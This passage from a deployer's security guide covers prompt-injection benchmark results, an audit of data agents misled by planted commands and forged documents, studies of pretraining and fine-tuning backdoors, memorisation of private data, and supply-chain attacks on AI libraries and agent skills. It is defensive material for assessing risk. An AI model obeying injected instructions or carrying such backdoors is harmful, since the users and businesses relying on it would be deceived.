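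Gray Swan, a security company that organises such competitions, has turned the attacks that transferred best into a fixed benchmark. It also builds an automated attacker, which it trained against earlier Claude models on a set of test scenarios and then ran against Claude Fable 5.1 on the same scenarios. Anthropic published the results of both in September 2026, together with its own browser test.

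| Surface and attack | Tries per scenario | Success without injection defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, fixed attacks | 15 | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, fixed attacks | 15 | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Computer use, fixed attacks | 15 | 4.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, trained attacker | 200 | 9.26% of tries, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 200 | 56.87% of tries, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
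| Computer use, trained attacker | 200 | 0.07% of tries, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 10 | 2.64% of tries, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The first three rows give the chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeds, and the others give the share of all tries that succeed. The defences are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A program checked whether each injection in that test had worked, and Anthropic chose the environments so that the model always encountered the attack.

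The ranking of channels depends on the attacker. Computer use is the weakest surface against the fixed attacks and the strongest against the trained attacker. In coding, the attack success rate against the same model is 0.3% for the fixed attacks and 56.87% for the trained attacker. The real gap is wider, because the lower figure allows 15 tries and the higher one counts single tries. The shop assistant most resembles the tool-use row. That row's 0.0% is encouraging, but Anthropic reports no trained-attacker result for that surface, and the trained attacker raised the rate in coding.

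When Anthropic's misuse classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer in its place. In the test with the stronger attacker, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests without one. An owner whose provider uses a fallback model should list that model too, since it reads the same emails.

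The number of tries also matters, but its effect varies by scenario. Successes cluster in particular scenarios, so an owner cannot tell from an average success rate whether theirs is one of them. If each try had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 9.26% per try, 200 tries would then break practically every scenario, yet nine of the 40 were not broken. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks on computer use without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

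It is therefore useful to record beside each input what an attacker needs for another attempt. Sending another email is free, while another delivery note requires another order. The success rate for a single attempt may be a fair estimate of the risk from delivery notes, but it greatly underestimates the risk from email.

Comparisons between developers are rougher. On the fixed benchmark with 15 tries, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time overall against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Anthropic. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks to Anthropic's 1,804, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without defences specific to injection. The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic's September figure for the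 same model is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

Models change even faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so an owner should look up the figures for the exact version in use. Even those figures come from running the model in someone else's harness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* sensibly recommends testing the connectors, retrieval systems, uploads and browsing tools as well as the model.

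### The audit of six data agents

Injection benchmarks mostly test for harmful actions, but an input can also do damage by being false. Wang and colleagues tested for both in their June 2026 audit of six data agents, which answer business questions by querying databases and running code. Four were open source (DeepAnalyze, DataInterpreter, LAMBDA and DB-GPT) and two were commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent).

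The researchers assumed two kinds of attacker, an outsider who supplies data and a user who types requests. Neither could change the model, the code or the policies. The researchers devised 14 techniques and prepared 25 test cases for each, and they finalized all 350 cases before running any. Repeat runs on other models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

An attempt to hijack the agent counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect. An attempt to mislead it succeeded if the agent's answer was within 10% of the figure the attacker wanted. An attempt to drain resources succeeded if the request used more than five times the tokens or running time of a harmless one. The success rates for planted content were as follows.

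| What the attacker plants | Four open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands in table cells or column comments | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| Program code in free-text fields | 16–68% | 0% | Not tested |
| False facts in descriptions and notes | 0–40% | 24% | 8% |
| False content in an uploaded file that the agent converts and stores | 8–76% | 44% | Not tested |
| A document that contradicts the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
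| A forged policy document that looks newer or fuller | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |

Databricks blocked every planted command, often citing the policy it was following, but it accepted most of the planted documents. A filter that looks for instructions would miss a false statement about how to calculate revenue, because the statement contains no instructions. The owner has to tell the agent which source to use when two conflict. Wang and colleagues found that agents without such a rule fall back on their own preferences.

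Each percentage rests on 25 cases, so the difference between 80% and 84% is one case. The researchers gave BigQuery the planted documents as plain text, which skips the step where the service extracts text from a file. The BigQuery figures therefore apply to false content that has already reached the agent.

Changing the model made some attacks more successful and others less so. With DB-GPT as the fixed harness, attacks using documents that contradict the database succeeded 52% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 8% to 12% on three other models. Planted database commands succeeded 24% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2, 44% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% on GPT-5.2. An owner who switches models should retest every input, including those through which attacks rarely succeeded before.

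Among the agents that connected reliably to the database, a successful hijack most often changed the agent's plan or memory in a way that carried into later turns. Attacks that planted false facts in descriptions and notes often failed because the agents seldom fetched those fields. DataInterpreter looked safest of the open-source agents largely because it often failed to connect to the database, and in those runs the planted text never reached it. Before concluding that a defence worked, an assessor should check the log to confirm that the test text entered the context.

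## Listing the data that shaped the model

Training data reached the model before the owner installed it, so it doesn't appear in any request log. The owner usually can't open it either, so the assessor has to rely on documents and suppliers' answers. The list needs separate entries for three kinds of data. Pretraining data is the very large body of text, mostly from the web, from which a model first learns language. Fine-tuning data is a smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers, that adapts the model to a job. Feedback data comes from people using the model, and includes ratings, choices between two answers and logged conversations that go into a later round of training.

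Each kind of data carries two risks. Someone may have planted text in it to change how the model behaves, and the model may have memorised private text that it could repeat to a stranger.

### Who could have written it

| Data | Who could have written to it | What a deployer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who publishes on the web | A public summary, or the full text for a few open models |
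| Developer's fine-tuning | The developer's staff, contractors and other models | General descriptions |
| Deployer's fine-tuning | Whoever wrote the records the deployer chose | Everything, if someone kept records |
| Feedback and logged conversations | Anyone who can use the model or rate its answers | The deployer's own settings and contract, and the provider's stated policy for everyone else |

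The first row includes people who have no website. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a public comment under someone else's page would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They put test comments into saved copies of such pages and ran them through the software used to build an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in the same training set. Advertisements can reach an agent that browses the web, but they did not get through here because their text is missing from the archived pages.

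Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, some of which would have blocked automated comments. They also tested only one set of filters, so the figure is a rough guide to what a commercial developer's pipeline would let through.

### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. This was the largest experiment on planted pretraining data at the time.

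The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, text amount and poison count three times, for 72 models in total.

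The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the context. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, while leaving its writing otherwise normal. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

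Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to most deployers because they choose that data themselves. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A large set of clean examples therefore offers little protection against a fixed number of poisoned ones.

The pretraining result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial model pay out refunds. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic points out that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write unsafe code or bypass safeguards. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and the researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a side experiment, more training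 on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, rather than writing enough of them.

### What 2026 work has changed

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model take a harmful action after later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They gave each agent 32 tries per prompt and counted the attack as a success if any try produced that command.

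With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that could turn up in ordinary work, and on 10.5% when it was an odd string in material the agent had to read. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an owner's usual quality checks would not reveal the backdoor.

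The backdoor survived clean training, which answers one question that the 2025 study left open. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to cause harmful actions. Here, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the odd string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and found that larger models lost more of it in later training. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the preference shifted by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest and largest models. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in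 the largest. The two teams planted different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes, so both results may be right. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that also suggests the behaviour matters. At the same poisoning rate, three of four planted behaviours measurably outlasted later training, while a backdoor for bypassing safeguards persisted less.

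Later training can also weaken or strengthen a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean preference data switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. An owner therefore can't assume that a developer's later training removed any earlier backdoor.

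Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report the most awkward result for an assessor in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, all requested by a user called Michael. A copy of the same model had written the lists under instructions to answer in German, though the lists contained no German. The fine-tuned model still answered in English. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, and the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that the name and the task always occurred together in the first set, so training did not link German to the name until the clean lists supplied a contrast.

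An assessor has to test the model trained on the final mixture of the supplier's dataset and the shop's own data, because a supplier's dataset that passes a test by itself may still cause problems once it is mixed in.

### Private data that comes back out

Memorisation is hard to measure because a good model can complete a predictable sentence it has never read. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing text from the training data with similar text from outside it. The study used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and checked whether the model could exactly continue each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended.

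For continuations of 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages, against a baseline of 0.04% for other passages. For 10 tokens, the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. A claim that a model has leaked a record needs this kind of comparison, especially if the leaked text is short.

A model that memorises little on average can still memorise much of a particular text. By the same method, Cooper and colleagues judged that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, but that range is too wide to help determine whether a model memorised a particular record. A model may also have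 memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails.

For most deployers, their own fine-tuning data is a greater concern. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth, and knowing even a little about the person's situation substantially improved their results. They assumed the attacker could see the probability the model gives to each token, which a chat window doesn't show, so an ordinary customer would probably do worse.

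A fine-tuned model can memorise personal details that appear only in its training inputs, even if the answers it learns to give leave them out. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that models memorised some names this way, using data that included 26,306 hospital discharge summaries. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often models output it, so removing duplicates is a weak safeguard. Fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number of names output by models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Models that had never seen these private records also produced some correct names, presumably by guessing common ones, which is another reason to compare against a baseline.

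Szep and colleagues also compared ways to reduce leakage. Training the finished model to withhold or forget names gave the steadiest results. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, cut one measure of leakage by over 60% on the discharge summaries, but training was unstable. Removing such details before training is simpler when the task doesn't need them.

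### What can be documented

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant as a "common minimal baseline". The template begins with the provider, the model, the types of data and the overall size of the training data, and has a field for the summary's version, with links to earlier ones. Later parts cover the sources by broad kind, including web crawls and data from users. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site, the duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, so an older model may not have a summary yet.

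The summary helps an assessor to fill in the pretraining row and to see whether the provider trains on users' conversations. It can't show whether a particular document was in the data. The form also leaves room for trade secrets, as the compliance company ISMS.online explains in *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*

Providers' own disclosures vary much more. The developers of OLMo published their training data, so an assessor can search it for a customer's name. Most commercial providers describe theirs in a few paragraphs of a system card. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can also study published sources and filters. The assessor should also read the provider's contract and the account settings, which may determine whether the shop's own conversations are used to train future models.

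A deployer can document its own fine-tuning data completely, provided it starts before training. The usual form is a lineage record, which follows data from its source through each change to its use. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an auditable chain with a minimum set of fields at every stage. For a fine-tuning set, useful fields are:

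- the system the records came from, and the dates they cover
- who could write to that system at the time
- what the deployer removed, and with which program
- a hash of the final file
- every other dataset in the mixture, with its share and the order of training
- the exact base model and the name of the resulting model

Deployers tend to leave the data mixture off this list. It belongs there because, in the German example, the same 5,000 records were harmless in one mixture and created a backdoor in another.

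### Recording an unknown

This part of the map will stay incomplete even if every supplier cooperates. A provider can't read trillions of words, and its filters can miss text that looks ordinary. Testing the finished model can also miss problems, because nobody can try every possible trigger.

The entry for each unknown should therefore give the reason for it. A provider that declines to answer may change its mind, and one that hasn't replied needs a reminder, but some questions have no answer that anyone could give. For the shop assistant's base model, an entry might look like this:

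| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did anyone plant text in the pretraining data? |
| Whom we asked | The model provider, 1 December 2026 |
| Reply | It filters its data but doesn't publish a full list of sources |
| Status | Unknown, and no available test would settle it |
| Working assumption | Anyone who publishes on the web may have influenced the model |
| What limits the harm | Checks outside the model on send_email and issue_refund |
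| Ask again | When the model version or the public summary changes |

The working assumption lets the assessor continue the map without an answer. The next row follows advice from Hu and colleagues, who consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to guarantee clean data. Such a check works whether a bad request comes from a planted document or a recent email.

### The shop assistant's old tickets

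Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model on 40,000 support tickets from 2019 to 2024, so that the assistant would answer in the style of its best staff. Customers wrote about half of the text. They described faulty goods, and some explained that they were ill, short of money or moving house to get away from someone. Some details are about people who never contacted the shop, such as the recipient of a gift or a neighbour who took in a parcel. Anyone who emailed the shop could open a ticket, so the tickets also include text from strangers. Staff wrote the replies, and sometimes pasted in order records with addresses and delivery notes.

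Before the fine-tuning, only support staff could read the tickets. Now anyone who uses the chat or emails the shop might receive part of one in a reply. The shop can check a customer's permissions before a retrieval index returns a passage, but it can't do the same for what a fine-tuned model has memorised. PortSwigger advises giving a model only data that its lowest-privileged user may see, and applies this to fine-tuning data in particular. The shop's lowest-privileged user is an anonymous visitor, so the shop should not have fine-tuned the model on tickets that still contained names, addresses and personal stories.

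Deleting a ticket from the helpdesk doesn't remove it from the model. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, the shop needs the lineage record to find which models used the ticket, and the dependable remedy is to retrain from the base model without it. If the shop holds back a random sample of tickets from the next training run, it can compare how often the model reproduces details from those tickets and from the tickets used in training. A clear difference would be evidence of memorisation, though the absence of one would prove little.

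The risk of planted behaviour is smaller for these tickets, because customers wrote the requests but staff wrote the replies that the model learned to imitate. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker controlled both the requests and the replies. The shop would lose much of this protection if it trained its next model on the assistant's logged conversations, because customers can influence the assistant's replies. If it kept only the conversations that customers rated highly, customers would also choose the examples. The map should list everyone who can use the chat or email the shop today as a possible author of the next model's training data, unless the shop has decided not to train on those logs.

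## Listing the dependencies

The shop wrote only a small part of its assistant. Other organisations supplied the model, most of the code and perhaps some of the tools. Any supplier of these dependencies can change what the assistant does. A hostile library is a program, so it can do harm without involving the model, whereas a hostile email has to influence the model first.

The assessor should build the list from files on the running system, because developers tend to remember only the libraries they chose. The lock file lists every software library in the build with its exact version, including the libraries that other libraries require. The harness configuration lists the models and the tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to a model, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Skills, which are small packages of written instructions for the model and sometimes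 scripts, usually have their own folder.

### What each supplier could do

| Component | What a compromised supplier could do |
|---|---|
| Hosted model service | Read every context it receives, and change any answer or tool request |
| Downloaded model file | Plant a hidden behaviour; in some file formats, also run code when the file loads |
| Software library | Run any code with the rights of the program that loads it |
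| Agent framework | The same, and also alter the context, the tool calls and the log |
| Tool server | Read what the model sends it, return any text, and put instructions in its tool descriptions |
| Skill | Put instructions in the context and run scripts on the machine |
| Embedding model | Decide which passages the retriever finds, and so hide or promote documents |
| Safety classifier | Let through what it should block, or block ordinary customers |

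If an outside company hosts the embedding model or the safety classifier, that company also receives the text the model processes. For an embedding model, that text can be the whole document collection.

A tool may have access to far more than its description mentions. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool usually can't see the conversation unless the model passes it on, but that it inherits the agent's other privileges. These include access to the file system, where the agent's memory, documents and passwords are often stored. A tool that converts pounds to euros needs only an amount, but if it runs on the same machine and under the same account as the shop assistant, it can also read the file that holds the payment service's key.

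The entry for each tool should record where it runs and under which account. A tool server on its supplier's machine can access only what the harness sends it. A skill runs locally, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that installing one typically gives it all the user's privileges with little scrutiny.

### Three malicious releases in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a team call models from many providers through one interface. It stores the team's provider keys, which *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls the most valuable in an AI system. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026.

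On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python programmers install libraries. They searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) provisionally attributes the attack to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while building its releases. Tools used only during the build therefore belong on the dependency list, even though customers never run them.

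PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry quarantined the files. LiteLLM reported an exposure of about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because PyPI runs the registry. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected. Automated builds can download the same file many times, so the number of affected organisations is unknown.

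A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, the malware kept starting new processes until the host machine crashed. The research company FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* that it was the first to report the release to PyPI. It did so 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies*, LiteLLM had been installed as an indirect dependency of an MCP plugin in Cursor, a code editor. Somebody who listed only the libraries they had chosen would have missed LiteLLM.

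The second attack began with a key that nobody revoked. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give the maintainers' account:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to the project's internal platform for running agents. The team removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token stored there. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the organisation's owner and gave control of every repository.
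3. The attacker used that access to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker used the owner's token to disable restrictions on the release program, then pointed the program at a malicious copy of the code.
5. On 21 October, the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required an account locked to a device in the office, but the team had relaxed that rule earlier in the week.

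The release went out at about 11:40 UTC. The maintainers learned of it shortly before 13:00, PyPI froze it by 13:23, and the last infected container images (copies of the program packaged with everything it needs to run) were gone by 14:20. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

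After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began signing its container images. The October release came from the new process, and LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built and signed it. A signature shows where a release came from, but not whether the people controlling the pipeline that day were authorized to do so.

The third case is Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents in Python. On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of it 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) brings together analyses by eight security companies. PyPI had quarantined both versions by the next day, but nobody had established how the attackers gained the right to publish. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* lists the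 targets as secrets for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for two services that build software, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions.

The package added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran in every Python program in that environment, including those that didn't use the framework. It also requested new access tokens from the cloud platform. SafeDep, one of the eight companies, warned that replacing stored passwords does not cover those tokens. An owner cleaning up after such an attack needs to know which credentials the machine could request as well as which were stored on it.

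### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. For an ordinary library, the usual fields are:

- name, supplier and version, which let the owner match the component to a security warning
- a hash of the file, which shows whether two copies with the same version number are identical
- the other components it depends on, which reveal indirect dependencies
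- its licence
- any known vulnerabilities

The list is most useful when somebody announces an attack. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a library for calling the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM could quickly rule out any effect on its software, because it calls Mistral's service directly and doesn't install or import the library. That malware ran only when a program imported the library, but the malware in Microsoft's framework ran without an import. The list should therefore cover everything installed in the environment, whether or not the owner's code uses it.

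CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software bills of materials, and both have extensions for machine learning. CycloneDX attaches a model card to each model, with fields for its task, architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. It also has entries for outside services, which can be used to list a hosted model or a remote tool server. SPDX has one profile for AI models and another for datasets, and can link a model to its datasets with a "trained on" relationship. Its AI profile includes fields for energy consumption, safety risk and the use of sensitive personal information.

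These fields mostly describe a model as its developer delivered it. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) explains that this is not enough for agents, because a list of dependencies may show that an agent imports a browser library but not whether it can send an external email without approval. In April 2026, Chu, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposed an agent bill of materials that adds the prompt, the memory and the tool servers. The table compares this proposal with CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0, both from 2024. An owner should check whether newer versions of those two formats have filled any of the gaps.

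| Information | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0 | Chu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Training data | Datasets in the model card | Separate dataset profile | Optional link to the origin of fine-tuning data |
| Test results and limitations | Yes | Yes | No field |
| System prompt | No field of its own | No field of its own | Hash and origin, both required |
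| Starting contents of memory | No field of its own | No field of its own | Optional hash |
| What a tool may read, write or run | No field of its own | No field of its own | Permissions field |
| Signature on the tool manifest | No field of its own | No field of its own | Optional |
| Date of last security review | No field of its own | No field of its own | Yes |

The proposal covers what the agent can do better than it covers the quality of the model, so an owner may want fields from both kinds of list. CycloneDX accepts custom fields, so combining them doesn't require a new file format. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) takes this approach with a CycloneDX-compatible list that records each skill's name, version, hash, declared permissions, dependencies, trust score and known vulnerabilities. Existing vulnerability-management software can read the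 list.

Hosted models are hard to include in such a list because the owner can't hash a file that the provider keeps. Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to one exact version of the service, but acknowledges that the owner would then have to trust the provider. The proposal is not yet a standard.

*AgentFlow* (2026) extends the bill of materials to cover the connections between components, such as which agent can call which tool and what check guards a high-impact action. It finds these by analysing the source code. An owner who has done the rest of the mapping will already have most of this information and can refer to the map in the bill of materials.

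Suppose the shop gets read_mailbox and send_email from a tool server that another company wrote. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Mail connector (tool server) |
| Supplier | Outside company, with a named security contact |
| Version | 2.4.1, fixed in the lock file |
| Package hash | Recorded in the lock file |
| Where it runs | On the harness's machine, under the same account |
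| Declared permissions | Read the shop's inbox; send from the shop's address |
| Inherited access | Memory files, and the settings file with the payment key |
| Manifest hash | Recorded at approval, 1 December 2026 |
| Fetched while running | Tool descriptions, at every connection |
| Last review | 1 December 2026 |

Chu's proposal has no row for inherited access. The shop should add one, because the declared permissions make it look as though this component can't harm the payment system. Moving the connector to its own account, with no access to the other files, would leave that row empty.

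### Components that arrive later

A bill of materials describes the system at one moment, so it can miss components that arrive later. *SkillScreen* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious skills, notes that a skill's scripts and reference files can load while the agent works. If those files are in the package, a hash of the whole package covers them. If the skill downloads them from the web, they may change between runs while the skill's hash stays the same. Liu and colleagues searched for skills that download and run outside code, among other patterns.

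The assessor can look for downloads by reading a component's code and instructions for addresses, and by running the component on an isolated machine to see which addresses it contacts. Neither method is complete, since a component may fetch something only under conditions that the test didn't create. The safest course is to block outgoing connections by default and allow only the addresses on the list. A download from any other address then fails, and the owner finds out.

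Tool descriptions can also change after approval. Many harnesses fetch the tool manifest from the server at each connection, so the supplier can add new instructions to a description without releasing a new package. The bill of materials would look the same unless it included a hash of the manifest.

### Pinning versions and comparing descriptions

Pinning fixes each dependency to one exact version, so a new build can't pick up a release that nobody has examined. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations around the time of the March attack were unpinned and took the latest version. Users of the project's official container image, which pinned its dependencies, were not affected.

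Pinning a dependency by version number alone gives weak protection. Until July 2026, somebody with stolen publishing rights could have added a new file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. Willison (2026) quotes the registry's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no case where anyone had done this. A lock file with hashes also protects against it, because the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records versions without hashes.

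Container image names can mislead in the same way. According to Cornelißen, the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images during the October attack. An owner who wants a fixed image has to refer to it by its hash.

Pinning doesn't help an owner who pins a malicious version in the hour after its release. To reduce this risk, PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, for example, three days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out all three malicious releases described above, since PyPI quarantined each within about a day. However, it also delays urgent security fixes unless the owner exempts them, as some update tools do by default. A cooldown also relies on somebody else finding the problem first. Researchers scan new packages regularly, but in March a crash played a large part in the discovery.

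Comparing a tool's description with an approved copy serves the same purpose as pinning a version. When staff approve a tool, the harness saves the full manifest and its hash. At each later connection, it computes the hash again and, if the two differ, disables the tool until a person has read the changes. The harness needs the saved text because the hash alone can't show what changed. The comparison should include the parameters as well as the descriptions, since *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) finds that both affect how an agent plans and calls tools. Frequent harmless edits make this check less effective, because staff who see a warning every week will soon approve it without reading the changes.

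Chu also describes a proposal for servers to authenticate their manifests. That would stop an impostor, but not a supplier who turned hostile or an attacker who had taken over the supplier's systems.

Comparing descriptions can't detect a change in the code behind them. In an incident Chu recounts, a compromised server for the email service Postmark added a blind-copy address to outgoing messages, so an attacker received a copy of each one. A server can do that without changing its description. If the shop's mail connector runs on the supplier's machine, the shop can't pin the connector's code either. But it can compare the recipients in the mail provider's log with those the model requested, which would expose an extra address on the first message.

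### How common malicious skills are

In one of the more careful measurements, Liu and colleagues collected all 98,380 skills they could find in two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16% of the skills collected. The registries removed all 157.

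The true rate is probably higher. The researchers treated the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as likely benign, and they stopped each run after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before doing anything malicious could have escaped detection. Their count also leaves out careless mistakes, private collections, skills that vendors curate themselves and all MCP servers.

Other figures are far higher because they count skills whose code could be dangerous, not only those confirmed to be. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier study flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky and that a Cisco scanner rated 10.7% as critical. A skill that reads a password from the system's settings, for example, may be stealing it or may need it to log in. An owner who sees a headline percentage should check whether the researchers counted possible or confirmed threats.

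Chu cites an estimate that 5% of tool servers have malicious instructions in their descriptions and 43% are open to command injection, in which text supplied to a tool runs as a command. The survey describes these figures as preliminary. They come from a study of hundreds of open-source servers and can't be compared directly with the 0.16%.

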